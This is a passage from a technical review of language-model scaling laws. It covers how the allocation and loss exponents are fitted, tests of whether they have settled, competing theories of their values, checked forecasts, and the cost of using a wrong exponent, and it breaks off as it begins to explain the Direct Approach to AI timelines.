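Over 9,216 fits to noisy simulated data with very unequal exponents and drifting centres, the worst error in ξ was 716 percent with parabolas, 44 percent with Hoffmann and colleagues' version of the direct fit and 34 percent with variable projection. A direct fit from a single random starting point could be wrong by 296 percent, so the direct fit is reliable only with a careful search. Some of these fits used as few as two budgets with four runs each. In a separate test under ideal conditions, with equal exponents and centred sizes, the variance of the parabola estimate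 was still about eight times as high.

Even with a better fitting method, the estimated exponent depends on which runs are included. Variable projection gives ξ = 0.567 for 217 of the Chinchilla runs, all below 10^21 FLOP. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit to 240 runs, without that limit, implies 0.513. The two fits also measure error differently, but changing the error measure moved Czech and colleagues' estimate only to about 0.557. The remaining difference is in the same direction as the bend that Hoffmann and colleagues saw, with a lower exponent at higher budgets.

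### Too few ratios of tokens to parameters

Many studies train all their models at one ratio of tokens to parameters, so D = kN. The excess loss is then

A·N^(−α) + B·k^(−β)·N^(−β)

If α and β are equal, the two terms merge into (A + B·k^(−α))·N^(−α), and only the sum in brackets can be estimated. Many combinations of A and B give the same sum and fit equally well, but they predict different losses at any other ratio. An IsoFLOP curve crosses many ratios, so a study run at a single ratio cannot determine the best model size.

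Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that the problem is nearly as bad when α and β are close but not equal. The condition number, which measures how much worse the data determine one combination of A and B than another, grows as 1/(α − β)².

Training at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters can also make the loss exponent drift. The penalties for limited parameters and limited data stay in constant proportion on the compute-optimal frontier, but at a fixed ratio they do so only if α and β are equal. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the local exponent at a fixed ratio moves from 0.170 towards 0.143 as compute grows. The exponent really does change for those runs, though it is constant on the frontier.

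Kricheli and colleagues compared two experimental designs in a study of about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters. One design used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other combined ten model sizes with 12 dataset sizes in a grid. The fixed-ratio design fitted its own runs better (average R² of 0.985, against 0.953 for the grid) but predicted new runs worse (0.837 against 0.932). The grid had the lower prediction error in 97.3 percent of 1,500 comparisons. On Wikipedia text, one pair of fits gave ξ = 0.36 for the fixed ratios and 0.68 for the grid. Neither value is reliable, since the grid's fit put the loss floor at zero.

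The practical benefit is less certain for larger models and more common ratios. The 1,500 comparisons repeat the fitting on the same training runs, so they do not measure how much new runs would vary. When Kricheli and colleagues used ratios of 10 to 15, the grid won 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be due to chance. In ten public collections of training runs, grid-like subsets won only about half the time.

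Kricheli and colleagues suggest using two widely separated ratios, with half the runs at each. Ratios of 20 and 400 pass their general test. Ratios of 20 and 100 fail it, but can still pass a more exact check for particular model sizes. Of the 24 published designs they examined, 11 passed, including Hoffmann and colleagues', whose ratios ran from 0.04 to 341. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) instead proposes choosing pilot runs one at a time, based on how much each is expected to improve the prediction at the target scale.

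### A formula that couples size and data

Even well-spread runs can give misleading exponents if the formula is wrong. Videau and colleagues propose the Skaling law, which adds one constant to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. With k below 1, the benefit of more data depends on model size, and increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the gains from increasing each alone. The outer power does not change where the loss is lowest at a fixed budget, so ξ is still β/(α+β). The loss exponent becomes η = kαβ/(α+β). Both exponents are constant, so coupling alone does not make the true exponents drift.

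However, fitting the additive Chinchilla formula to coupled data can produce apparent drift in the exponents. Videau and colleagues fitted both formulas to two sets of runs, 404 public ones (Farseer) and 134 of their own (SK-Grid). They then refitted both using only the low-compute edges of each grid, where either the model is small or the training is short. The table shows the loss exponents implied by the fitted constants.

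| Runs | Part of the grid | η, Chinchilla | η, Skaling | Floor, Chinchilla | Floor, Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | All | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Farseer | Cheap edges | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| SK-Grid | All | 0.16 | 0.10 | 1.75 | 1.14 |
| SK-Grid | Cheap edges | 0.21 | 0.11 | 2.16 | 1.18 |

Adding higher-compute runs to the fit on SK-Grid lowers the exponent from 0.21 to 0.16 with the Chinchilla formula but barely changes it with the Skaling law.

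The Skaling law also extrapolates better. The next table gives the average percentage error in the loss when both laws are fitted to the full grids.

| Held-out runs | Farseer, Chinchilla | Farseer, Skaling | SK-Grid, Chinchilla | SK-Grid, Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More data | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Far beyond the grid in both | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

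The Chinchilla formula had an R² above 0.99 inside both grids, so its good fit there did not reveal these errors. However, the Skaling law is only about as accurate as Chinchilla's for the most distant Farseer runs. The same is true on Hoffmann and colleagues' original data, because k is close to 1 there.

Better predictions do not prove that the lower loss exponents in the table are correct. Videau and colleagues point out that k and the floor can compensate for each other, because a smaller k makes the excess loss fall more slowly and a lower floor then fits the same runs. None of their runs is large enough to show the loss levelling off, so the data do not yet determine how much of the loss is floor. The choice between the formulas changes η by more than a third.

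### The same runs in a different window

In the power-law random features model, moving the fitting window changed ξ by more than 0.1. Barkeshli and colleagues found similar sensitivity in small transformers trained to predict the next step of random walks on random graphs or the next token of ordinary text. The fitted constants depended on the window in nearly all cases, and also when they refitted the Chinchilla data.

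Their confidence intervals do not include this source of error. They calculated the intervals by keeping the model and dataset sizes fixed, randomly flipping the signs of the residuals and refitting the curve thousands of times, which measures the effect of noise within one window. They also had to trim most of their compute ranges by hand, because the estimated optimum was unreliable near the edges of the grid or lay outside it. They suspect that exponents for language are more robust than those for random graphs, but leave a detailed test to later work.

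The fitted exponent can drift visibly even within a narrow window. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) split the fitted part of each training curve into an earlier and a later half and fitted each half separately. The later slope was smaller in every case, although each half covered only about a doubling of the training data seen.

### How a forecast widens with distance

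If the floor is known, an error of δ in the loss exponent changes the predicted excess loss by a factor of 10^(δz) at z decades from the middle of the fitted runs. An error of 0.01 therefore changes the prediction by about 10 percent at four decades.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates how much more efficient AI training has become, partly from the difference between the exponents of transformers and older LSTM networks. Its main estimate is a 3,360-fold gain, but varying the exponent while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed gave estimates from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

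The floor is usually uncertain too, and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* notes that errors in the floor are tied to errors in the slope. The table shows this for the refitted Chinchilla frontier. The outer columns shift the floor by two standard errors, as estimated by Besiroglu and colleagues, and use the exponent that keeps the losses at 10^19 and 10^21 FLOP unchanged.

| Compute (FLOP) | Floor 1.76, η = 0.165 | Floor 1.82, η = 0.178 | Floor 1.88, η = 0.195 |
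|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.558 | 2.553 | 2.548 |
| 10^23 | 2.01 | 2.03 | 2.05 |
| 10^25 | 1.88 | 1.91 | 1.95 |
| 10^27 | 1.81 | 1.86 | 1.91 |

At 10^20 FLOP, the three curves are within 0.01 nats of each other, less than the random variation between Kaplan and colleagues' runs. At 10^25, the outer two differ by 0.07 nats, which is three quarters of the excess loss in the middle column. The gap eventually approaches 0.12 nats, the difference between the floors. All three curves have constant exponents, so this range does not account for a changing exponent.

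### Test 1: slide the window

To test whether an exponent has settled, researchers can start by fitting it in a series of equal-width windows and plotting each estimate against the midpoint of its window. They should use the same floor in every window, then repeat the plot with a higher and a lower floor, because a wrong floor also bends the curve.

The windows have to be wide enough for a change in the exponent to stand out from the noise. Suppose the excess loss varies randomly by 4 percent between runs and there are four runs per decade. The difference between the exponents of two neighbouring one-decade windows then has a standard error of about 0.03. A crossover between two power laws whose exponents differ by 0.2 changes the exponent by at most 0.023 from one window to the next, so the noise would hide it. With two-decade windows, the standard error is about 0.012 and the change can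 reach 0.045.

*Extracting effective scaling exponents in finite-size hyperuniform systems* (2026), a physics paper, describes a way to avoid choosing the final fitting window by eye. The method scores each candidate window by combining the fit error with the variation of the local exponent, then selects the window with the lowest score. This makes the choice reproducible, but the selected window can still lie in a slow crossover that looks like a plateau.

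Fitting the exponent in a sliding window can reveal whether it drifts within the measured range, but not whether the drift comes from the networks, the sampling or poor tuning of the small models. It also cannot show whether an exponent that is constant over that range will stay constant beyond it.

### Test 2: hold out the largest runs

Researchers can hold out the runs that used the most compute, fit the scaling law to the rest and compare its predictions with the held-out losses. They should fix the formula and fitting range before looking at those losses.

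Videau and colleagues held out the eight runs that used the most compute at each of 14 token-to-parameter ratios in the Farseer data. The Chinchilla formula had an average error of 2.3 percent on these runs, compared with 0.6 percent for the Skaling law. At 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, which includes the usual 20, the Chinchilla formula's error was 3.5 percent. Researchers should therefore report errors separately for the ratios they plan to use.

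This test detects a formula that fails soon after the data end, but it can easily miss a slow drift in the exponent. In the middle of the same crossover, a line fitted over two decades would underestimate the excess loss one decade later by about 10 percent. At 10^22 FLOP on the Chinchilla frontier, this error is about 0.03 nats, which is only slightly more than the variation between runs, and a fitted floor could absorb some of it.

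### Test 3: compare rival formulas beyond the data

Researchers should compare the fit of a single power law with that of at least one formula whose exponent can change, such as a sum of two power laws. Barkeshli and colleagues compared power laws with exponential curves and found that power laws usually had between a fifth and a hundredth of the squared error. This rules out exponential decay but does not test whether the exponent is constant.

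Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, show a good way to make the comparison. They held out about a tenth of the runs, either those with the most compute or those with the most data. They refitted six formulas to 200 random resamples of the remaining runs and counted how often each had the lower error on the held-out runs. Their own formula, which adds a penalty for overfitting and caps the loss at that of a model that has learned nothing, had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests. On the highest-compute Chinchilla runs, its error was about 0.8 percent, while the Chinchilla formula's was 2.3 percent.

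A formula can lose such a comparison because the optimiser failed to find its best constants. On the Farseer runs with the most data, the nine-constant Farseer law had an error of about 0.7 percent in Bryant and Liu's study but 4.1 percent in Videau and colleagues'. The two studies used different held-out runs and error measures, but Videau and colleagues also suspected that the law was hard to fit.

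Comparing rival formulas on held-out runs can show which ones predict badly. But if several formulas predict those runs equally well and have different asymptotic exponents, the data do not determine the exponent.

### Test 4: simulate the whole procedure

Finally, researchers can replace their measured losses with losses calculated from a known formula. They should keep the real model sizes and token counts, add realistic noise, and repeat the whole analysis many times, including the choice of window.

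Testing the fitting procedure requires at least two simulated surfaces. One should have constant exponents, to show how much false drift the procedure creates. The other should contain a crossover, to show how often the procedure would detect real drift. Drift measured in real runs is good evidence of a changing exponent only if fits to the first surface rarely produce as much drift and fits to the second often do.

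*Detectability limits of scaling laws* (2026), which studies data on cities and organisms, derives the smallest difference between exponents that any method could detect in a given dataset. A simulation gives the smallest difference that one particular method could detect in a particular set of training runs.

Simulation can reveal errors caused by sampling, noise and fitting, but it cannot reveal a problem that is missing from both simulated surfaces, such as poor tuning of the smallest models.

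## Is there evidence that exponents have already settled?

Several theories derive the exponents of real networks, and developers have predicted the loss of large runs from much smaller ones to within a fraction of a percent. Both are evidence that the exponents are stable. But the theories give different values, and a forecast can be accurate even if the exponent drifts more than the small error suggests.

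### Exponents fixed by the network

*Neural Scaling Universality*, by Liu and Gore, makes the boldest case that the exponents are stable. It derives them from three mechanisms that should operate in almost any large language model.

The first is softmax, the function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities. As the model becomes nearly certain of the right token, the gradient that would make it more certain shrinks, and the loss falls as training time to the power −1/3. Training time here is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, which is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, D. The second mechanism is crowding. A model represents more concepts than its width m has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with each other, and the resulting error falls as 1/m. The third is averaging. Successive layers make similar small corrections, and their errors partly cancel,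 which leaves an error proportional to one over the depth ℓ. Together these give

L = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L_0

A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has N ≈ 12m²ℓ parameters. In the best shape, width and depth stay in proportion, so each grows as N^(1/3) and the size penalty falls as N^(−1/3). In the Chinchilla formula this means α = β = 1/3, which gives ξ = 1/2 and η = 1/6. Changing the data or architecture should alter only the coefficients.

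Liu and Gore mostly fit the coefficients with these exponents fixed, but they also let the exponents vary as a check. The table includes Pythia, a public family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

| Runs | Loss as a function of | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, four models | Training time | 0.333 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla, 235 runs | Tokens | 0.333 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
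| Chinchilla, 235 runs | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla, 235 runs | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer, 324 runs | Tokens | 0.333 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Farseer, 324 runs | Parameters | 0.333 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The agreement is good for a theory with no adjustable exponents, although two fitted values are more than two standard errors below the predictions. In a fit to seven IsoFLOP curves from the Chinchilla data, the best model size also grows as C^0.51. The fit imposed the predicted shape on each curve but let its minimum fall anywhere, so the result does test ξ. However, a straight line through seven points would average over the bend that Hoffmann and colleagues saw.

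The evidence for η = 1/6 is weaker. The fit to the compute-optimal losses has an R² of 0.9995, but the exponent was fixed in advance and the floor was free. The fit therefore shows that 1/6 is compatible with the data, but so is 0.178.

The results also depend on which runs are included. Liu and Gore leave out the 10 Chinchilla runs with the fewest tokens and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss, because they expect the law to hold only after sufficient training. They choose how many to drop by minimising the standard errors of the fixed-exponent fit, which favours dropping runs that disagree with it. When they let the exponents vary, their fit to the remaining Farseer runs implies η = 0.16, while the fits by Videau and colleagues to all 404 runs gave 0.13 or 0.07, depending on the formula.

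So the theory has its own finite-size effect, an early period that does not follow the law. According to the theory, current models are past that period. Barkeshli and colleagues found some support for this, at least over the range of the Chinchilla runs. They fitted the losses with a neural network instead of a formula and still obtained compute-optimal exponents close to earlier estimates.

### Exponents set by the text

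In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the data exponent from two measurements of a text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance n between them grows, which they model as n^(−b). The second is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls toward its limit as the model sees more context. They model the gap above that limit as n^(−g), where n is now the context length.

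With D training tokens, random sampling creates spurious correlations of about D^(−1/2). A model can learn to use a token n places back only if the true correlation is larger than this noise, so the useful context grows to

n* ∝ D^(1/(2b))

Substituting this length into n^(−g) gives an excess loss proportional to D^(−g/(2b)). This assumes that the model quickly learns to use the context within this length, so that the limited context length is the main source of error.

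| Text | b | g | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short synthetic stories) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the predictions by training transformers on increasing amounts of each text and fitting the exponent to the best losses. The 95 percent intervals overlapped the predicted ranges for fits to as many as 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories and to all 8 on WikiText. The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length depends on D, which is a harder test than matching one slope. Rescaling those curves as the theory prescribes brings them close to a single curve.

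They caution that the useful context in their experiments was only a few tens of tokens, even with the most data. They leave open whether the theory holds for trillions of training tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

In WikiText, the measured correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond, and the predicted exponent is based only on the first. At b = 0.94, 100,000 times as much data would lengthen the useful context about 460-fold, far past that break. If the theory is right, the data exponent should then change, unless g changes to compensate.

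The predicted exponents of 0.14 and 0.19 are well below the Chinchilla estimates of 0.28 to 0.37. Liu and Gore suggest that the two theories describe different stages of training, with the text's statistics controlling the early stage and softmax the later one. In that case, the exponent would rise during training. Part of the gap may simply arise because the rescaling by Cagnetta and colleagues multiplies the whole loss by n^g, which treats the loss floor as zero. Leaving out a floor lowers a fitted exponent.

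Comparing different texts would distinguish the theories more directly, since universality predicts the same exponent for every text. The two predictions in the table differ by 0.044, with a combined standard error of 0.028, so these two texts are not different enough to show which theory is right.

### Exponents set by the dimension of the data

Succi and colleagues cited an older theory that ties the size exponent to d, the number of independent directions in the data. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, imagine a network dividing a d-dimensional space into small cells and making a linear approximation in each. If the cells have side s, covering the space takes about s^(−d) of them, and the number of cells is proportional to N. The error of a linear approximation is about s², and the loss is about the square of that, s⁴. Hence

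L ∝ N^(−4/d)

This is a lower limit on the exponent, because a function with a simple structure can be easier to learn. The exponent was close to the limit for small networks trained to imitate other networks. For a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, Sharma and Kaplan measured d above 90, so the exponent should be at least about 0.04. Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076 and the refitted Chinchilla value of 0.348 both satisfy the limit, though the Chinchilla value would correspond to only about 11 dimensions. For language, the theory permits a wide range of exponents and does not establish that any has settled.

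The theory also predicts that the power law ends at a maximum model size whose logarithm grows in proportion to d. Reducing the error tenfold requires 10^(d/4) times as many parameters, which is 100 times as many for d = 8 and about 10^13 times as many for d = 53. With high-dimensional data, the power law can therefore hold over a very wide range of model sizes before the loss reaches its floor.

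The law could also end in a less benign way. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that the data may vary so little in some directions that only very large models can resolve them. Once a model does, the dimension d increases and the exponent falls. They found a hint of this in language, where d was about 7 within a single passage of 1,024 tokens but above 90 across different texts.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes exponents that depend on the data from those that do not. The error caused by random variation in a finite dataset or a network of finite width falls with exponent 1, whatever the data. The error caused by limited resolution has an exponent that depends on d, the dimension of the data manifold. In image experiments, replacing the dataset or adding noise strongly changed the second exponent, while merging the image classes into broader ones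 did not. This is evidence against universality in neural networks generally, but it may not apply to language models, where softmax has to produce sharply peaked predictions.

### What changes when networks learn features

The features in the solvable model, power-law random features, are fixed, while real networks change theirs during training. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) extends the model so that training can also strengthen useful features and weaken others.

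The effect of feature learning on the exponent depends on how hard the task is. Suppose that with fixed features and unlimited model size, the loss falls as r^(−s), where r is the number of steps. If s is at least 1, feature learning can lower the loss but doesn't change the exponent. If s is less than 1, feature learning raises the exponent to 2s/(1+s), nearly double for the hardest tasks, because the features that matter keep growing stronger and the model learns them ever faster.

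In the notation of Paquette and colleagues, the hard tasks are those with 2β < 1. When 2α > 1, these tasks fall in Phase Ia. The next table gives an example with α = 0.7 and β = 0.1.

| Exponent | Fixed features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Parameter count, ξ | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Loss, η | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Feature learning also adds a crossover that makes the loss curve steeper. If ρ is the speed at which features change relative to the output weights, the better exponent, χ, applies after about ρ^(−1/(1−χ)) steps. With χ = 0.60, this is about 300 steps for ρ = 0.1 and 100,000 steps for ρ = 0.01.

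Bordelon and colleagues tested the prediction on nonlinear networks. It closely matched the loss of networks learning functions on a circle and networks classifying a million images of digits. For networks trained on five million small photographs, the loss first followed the predicted exponent and then fell faster, so an experiment that stopped earlier would have seemed to confirm the exponent.

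The solvable model is therefore a poor source of numerical exponents for real networks. Bordelon and colleagues argue that real datasets usually behave like hard tasks. If so, they are also unlikely to match (0.7, 1.2), the point in Phase III where Paquette and colleagues measured a long drift. SGD noise does not affect the exponents in hard tasks, so the burn-in seen at that point would not occur. But the loss is still a sum of terms with different exponents, and the asymptotic terms still take time to dominate.

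### Forecasts checked against large runs

The most direct evidence for stable exponents comes from forecasts that developers later checked. The best-known is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began. The report describes the accuracy as high but gives no percentage.

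Later forecasts cover a smaller range of compute, but their errors have been published. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes one model in the open scaling suite Delphi, reports a forecast that the developers registered in advance for a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a similar test on transformers for particle physics, which fitted the Chinchilla-style law to 136 combinations of compute and model size and then predicted five larger runs. Saunders and colleagues trained one spiking language model beyond their grid.

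| Case | Compute relative to the largest fitted run | Largest run (FLOP) | Error in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | At least 10,000 times | Not published | "High accuracy" |
| Delphi | 300 times | 10^23 | Within 0.2% |
| Particle physics | Up to 113 times | 3.4 × 10^20 | 0.26% on average, 0.66% at most |
| Spiking language models | 10 times | 10^20 | 0.7% |

In the last case, the predicted value was 2.74 nats and the actual value was 2.76. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li, 2026) reports successful predictions at up to 1,000 times the compute of the fitted runs. Its model of the training process includes batch size and the number of updates, and predicted loss more accurately than the Chinchilla formula. A simple power law can also predict well if the training recipe stays the same. On the Farseer runs that used the most compute and were near the optimal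 ratio of tokens to parameters, a separate power law for each ratio had an error of 0.77 percent, slightly lower than the 0.88 percent of Videau and colleagues' own formula.

Other forecasts have been less accurate. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* reports an average error of 5.9 percent on held-out Pythia models and 10.2 percent on versions trained on deduplicated text, even with a method designed for changing exponents. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicted how often Pythia's largest model would solve benchmark problems. Its forecasts were useful only when the fitted models came within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute, and the fitted parameters became unreliable with smaller models. Success rates are harder to predict than loss, so this result is weaker evidence against stable loss exponents than a failed loss forecast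 would be.

Marin registered its forecast in advance, so it could not adjust the law after seeing the result. Registration also makes the Delphi case more persuasive than a success that a developer announces afterwards, because developers have little reason to publish failed forecasts.

Most of these forecasts test the loss exponent η and reveal little about the allocation exponent ξ, because a model of the wrong size has almost the same loss as the best one. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* obtained an allocation exponent of 0.67 from small pilot runs in the Chinchilla data. Two corrections lowered it to 0.56 and then 0.53, and the second reduced the extra loss from choosing the wrong model size at high compute by 76 percent.

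### How much drift can an accurate forecast hide?

Errors in total loss look small partly because most of that loss is the irreducible floor. On the refitted Chinchilla frontier at 10^23 FLOP, the excess above the floor is only about a tenth of the total loss, so a 0.2 percent error in the total is about a 2 percent error in the excess.

A calculation shows what an error of that size can rule out. Suppose the floor is 1.82 nats and the excess loss is the sum of two power laws. At 3 × 10^19 FLOP, the two terms are equal and their sum matches the Chinchilla excess. A researcher fits one power law and a floor to the exact losses at 3 × 10^18, 3 × 10^19 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP, then predicts the loss at 10^23 FLOP, extrapolating about as far as the Delphi forecast did.

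| True exponents | Fitted exponent | Fitted floor | True local exponent at 10^23 FLOP | Error in predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 and 0.21 | 0.185 | 1.84 | 0.173 | 0.2% |
| 0.13 and 0.23 | 0.194 | 1.88 | 0.161 | 0.5% |
| 0.08 and 0.28 | 0.236 | 2.03 | 0.113 | 1.4% |

In the first row, the forecast is as accurate as Delphi's, although the fitted exponent is 0.185 and the asymptotic one is 0.15. In the second, the error is only half a percent, although the fitted exponent is too high by 0.064. The forecasts can be accurate despite the wrong exponents because the fitted floor rises to compensate for the slowing decline. The forecast gets worse the further it extrapolates. In the first row, the predicted excess above the true floor is 2 percent too high at 10^23 FLOP and 18 percent too high at 10^26.

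The third row shows that a successful forecast is still some evidence about the exponent. If Delphi's losses resemble the Chinchilla frontier, a gap of 0.2 between the exponents, with the crossover inside the fitted range, would probably have produced a visible error. Accurate forecasts over two or three decades of compute count against large, fast changes in the exponent but leave room for slow ones. The GPT-4 forecast covers four decades and is the strongest evidence of these, but it sets no precise limit because its error was not published.

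### One-sixth or two exponents?

Universality implies that loss falls toward a floor as a power law with a single exponent of 1/6. The two-exponent fit in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* instead has a final exponent near 0.03 and a floor close to zero. These laws differ greatly asymptotically but can be hard to tell apart over a limited range.

The next table compares that paper's two-exponent curve for AdamW, with embeddings included in compute, to two simpler laws matched to it. The law with exponent 1/6 agrees with the curve at 3.6 × 10^18 and 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, and the law with a free exponent also agrees halfway between. Both stay within about 0.02 nats of the curve over that range.

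| Law | Floor | Loss at 10^22 FLOP | Loss at 10^23 FLOP | Loss at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two exponents, 0.211 and 0.030 | 0.11 | 2.29 | 2.12 | 1.72 |
| One free exponent, 0.105 | 1.63 | 2.31 | 2.16 | 1.89 |
| One exponent fixed at 1/6 | 2.08 | 2.37 | 2.28 | 2.14 |

A well-tuned run at 10^22 FLOP, on the same text and with the same recipe, could distinguish the 1/6 law from the two-exponent curve. It would use only about 13 times the compute of the paper's largest run. The predictions differ by 0.08 nats at that scale, about four times the variation between Kaplan and colleagues' runs, and by 0.15 nats at 10^23 FLOP. Any loss below 2.08 nats on this text would rule out this version of the 1/6 law.

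Smaller runs already provide some evidence against the 1/6 law. At 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP, the matched 1/6 law is about 0.08 nats above the two-exponent curve. Liu and Gore could reply that such small runs belong to the early period that their theory excludes. A larger run would therefore be the better test.

Distinguishing a scaling law with two exponents from one with a single free exponent is harder, because their predictions differ by less than 0.02 nats at 10^22 FLOP and by 0.04 at 10^23. Researchers would need several large runs with little random variation.

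Whole training curves could provide more evidence without a larger compute budget. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) subtracts a floor from the loss curves of compute-optimal models and rescales them so that the curves for all model sizes can coincide. It proves that this collapse is possible only if the compute-optimal loss frontier, minus the floor, is a power law. If the loss contains more than two power-law terms, the collapse is exact only in the limit of large scale. Small mismatches that shrink steadily as models grow would therefore suggest that the exponents are still settling, provided the small models were tuned as well as the large ones.

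## What happens when a fitted exponent is used to plan or forecast?

The effect of a wrong exponent depends on which exponent is wrong and how far it is extrapolated. An error of 0.05 in the parameter-count exponent ξ, extrapolated over four orders of magnitude in compute, wastes about 7 percent of a training budget. The same error in the loss exponent η causes a two- to fivefold change in the estimated compute needed to halve a language model's excess loss. Over extrapolations as long as those in some AI timelines, it changes the compute estimate by two or three orders of magnitude.

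### Errors in the predicted loss

Over four orders of magnitude of compute, an error of 0.05 in the loss exponent changes the predicted excess loss by a factor of 10^(0.05 × 4), or about 1.6.

At Llama 3's training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the loss on the refitted Chinchilla frontier is 0.075 nats above the irreducible loss. A forecaster extrapolating from four orders of magnitude less compute would predict an excess of 0.118 nats with an exponent 0.05 too low, and 0.047 nats with an exponent 0.05 too high. Both predictions of the total loss would still be within about 2 percent of the frontier's value, because most of the total is irreducible.

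The error from a wrong exponent grows with distance from the point where the forecaster holds the curve fixed, which may be far from the data. Hoffmann and colleagues give the data exponent as 0.28, while the unrounded value is 0.2849. Rounding the exponent without changing the coefficient B leaves the data penalty unchanged only at a dataset of one token. At 10^11 tokens, 11 orders of magnitude away, Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the rounding raises the penalty by about 13 percent, which they found was enough to explain why the published law's errors were not centred on zero.

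### Errors in the compute needed

Reducing the excess loss by a factor R takes R^(1/η) times the compute. Since η is in the denominator, the same error in η changes the compute estimate more when η is small. The table shows how many times more compute is needed to halve the loss that each exponent describes.

| Exponent | If the true value is 0.05 lower | If the exponent is right | If the true value is 0.05 higher |
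|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.7 times | 4 times | 3.5 times |
| 0.178 (refitted Chinchilla) | 220 times | 49 times | 21 times |
| 0.050 (Kaplan and colleagues, total loss) | Never | 1 million times | 1,024 times |

The ±0.05 tolerance of the d > 1,000 rule is therefore too loose for language models. Lowering the exponent from 0.178 to 0.15 stays within that tolerance but doubles the required increase in compute, from about 50 times to about 100 times.

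### Errors in dividing the budget

Errors in ξ are cheaper because the loss is nearly flat around the best model size. With the refitted constants, the best model for 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP has about 620 billion parameters and trains on about 10 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is 0.0382 nats and its data penalty is 0.0363. A model s times the best size must train on s times fewer tokens, so its excess loss is

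0.0382·s^(−0.348) + 0.0363·s^(0.366)

To express the mistake as wasted compute, we ask what smaller budget, divided optimally, would have reached the same excess loss. As a fraction of the actual budget, it is

(excess loss / 0.0745)^(−1/0.178)

If the model is 1.6 times too small, which is the size of the disagreement in the Llama 3 reanalysis, the two penalties are 0.0450 and 0.0306. Their sum is 1.4 percent above the minimum, and 1.014^(−5.6) is about 0.925, so the developer wastes about 7.5 percent of the compute.

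Using Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.73 instead of 0.50 to extrapolate over four orders of magnitude in compute makes the model 10^(0.23 × 4), or 8.3, times too large. The loss penalties for limited model size and limited data become 0.0183 and 0.0788, and their sum is 30 percent above the minimum. An optimal split between model size and data would reach the same loss with 1.303^(−5.6), or about 0.23, of the compute, so more than three quarters of it is wasted.

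| Error in ξ over four decades | Model too large by a factor of | Added loss (nats) | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.2 | 0.0002 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.001 | 7% |
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 0.004 | 26% |
| 0.23 | 8.3 | 0.023 | 77% |

In the last row, the developer wastes three quarters of the budget, but the model's loss is only 0.023 nats higher, about the size of the random variation between Kaplan and colleagues' runs. A laboratory that trains one large model could not notice the waste, which may help explain why developers followed the older rule for two years.

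The fraction of compute wasted grows with the budget when the exponent is wrong, but stays the same when only the coefficient is wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants to derive a formula for how much more compute the older rule needs. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, following that rule takes 3.7 times as much compute as the optimal division, and at 10^24 FLOP the formula gives about 18 times as much.

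### The Direct Approach to AI timelines

Some forecasters extend a loss law far beyond any existing training run. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposed a way to estimate how much compute would be enough to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The method, which became known as the Direct Approach, assumes that if an expert cannot tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model is at least as competent as the human.

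The calculation links this test to the loss:

1. If the loss floor E is the true unpredictability of human text, the excess loss L − E is the average evidence per token, in nats, that separates human text from the model's imitation.
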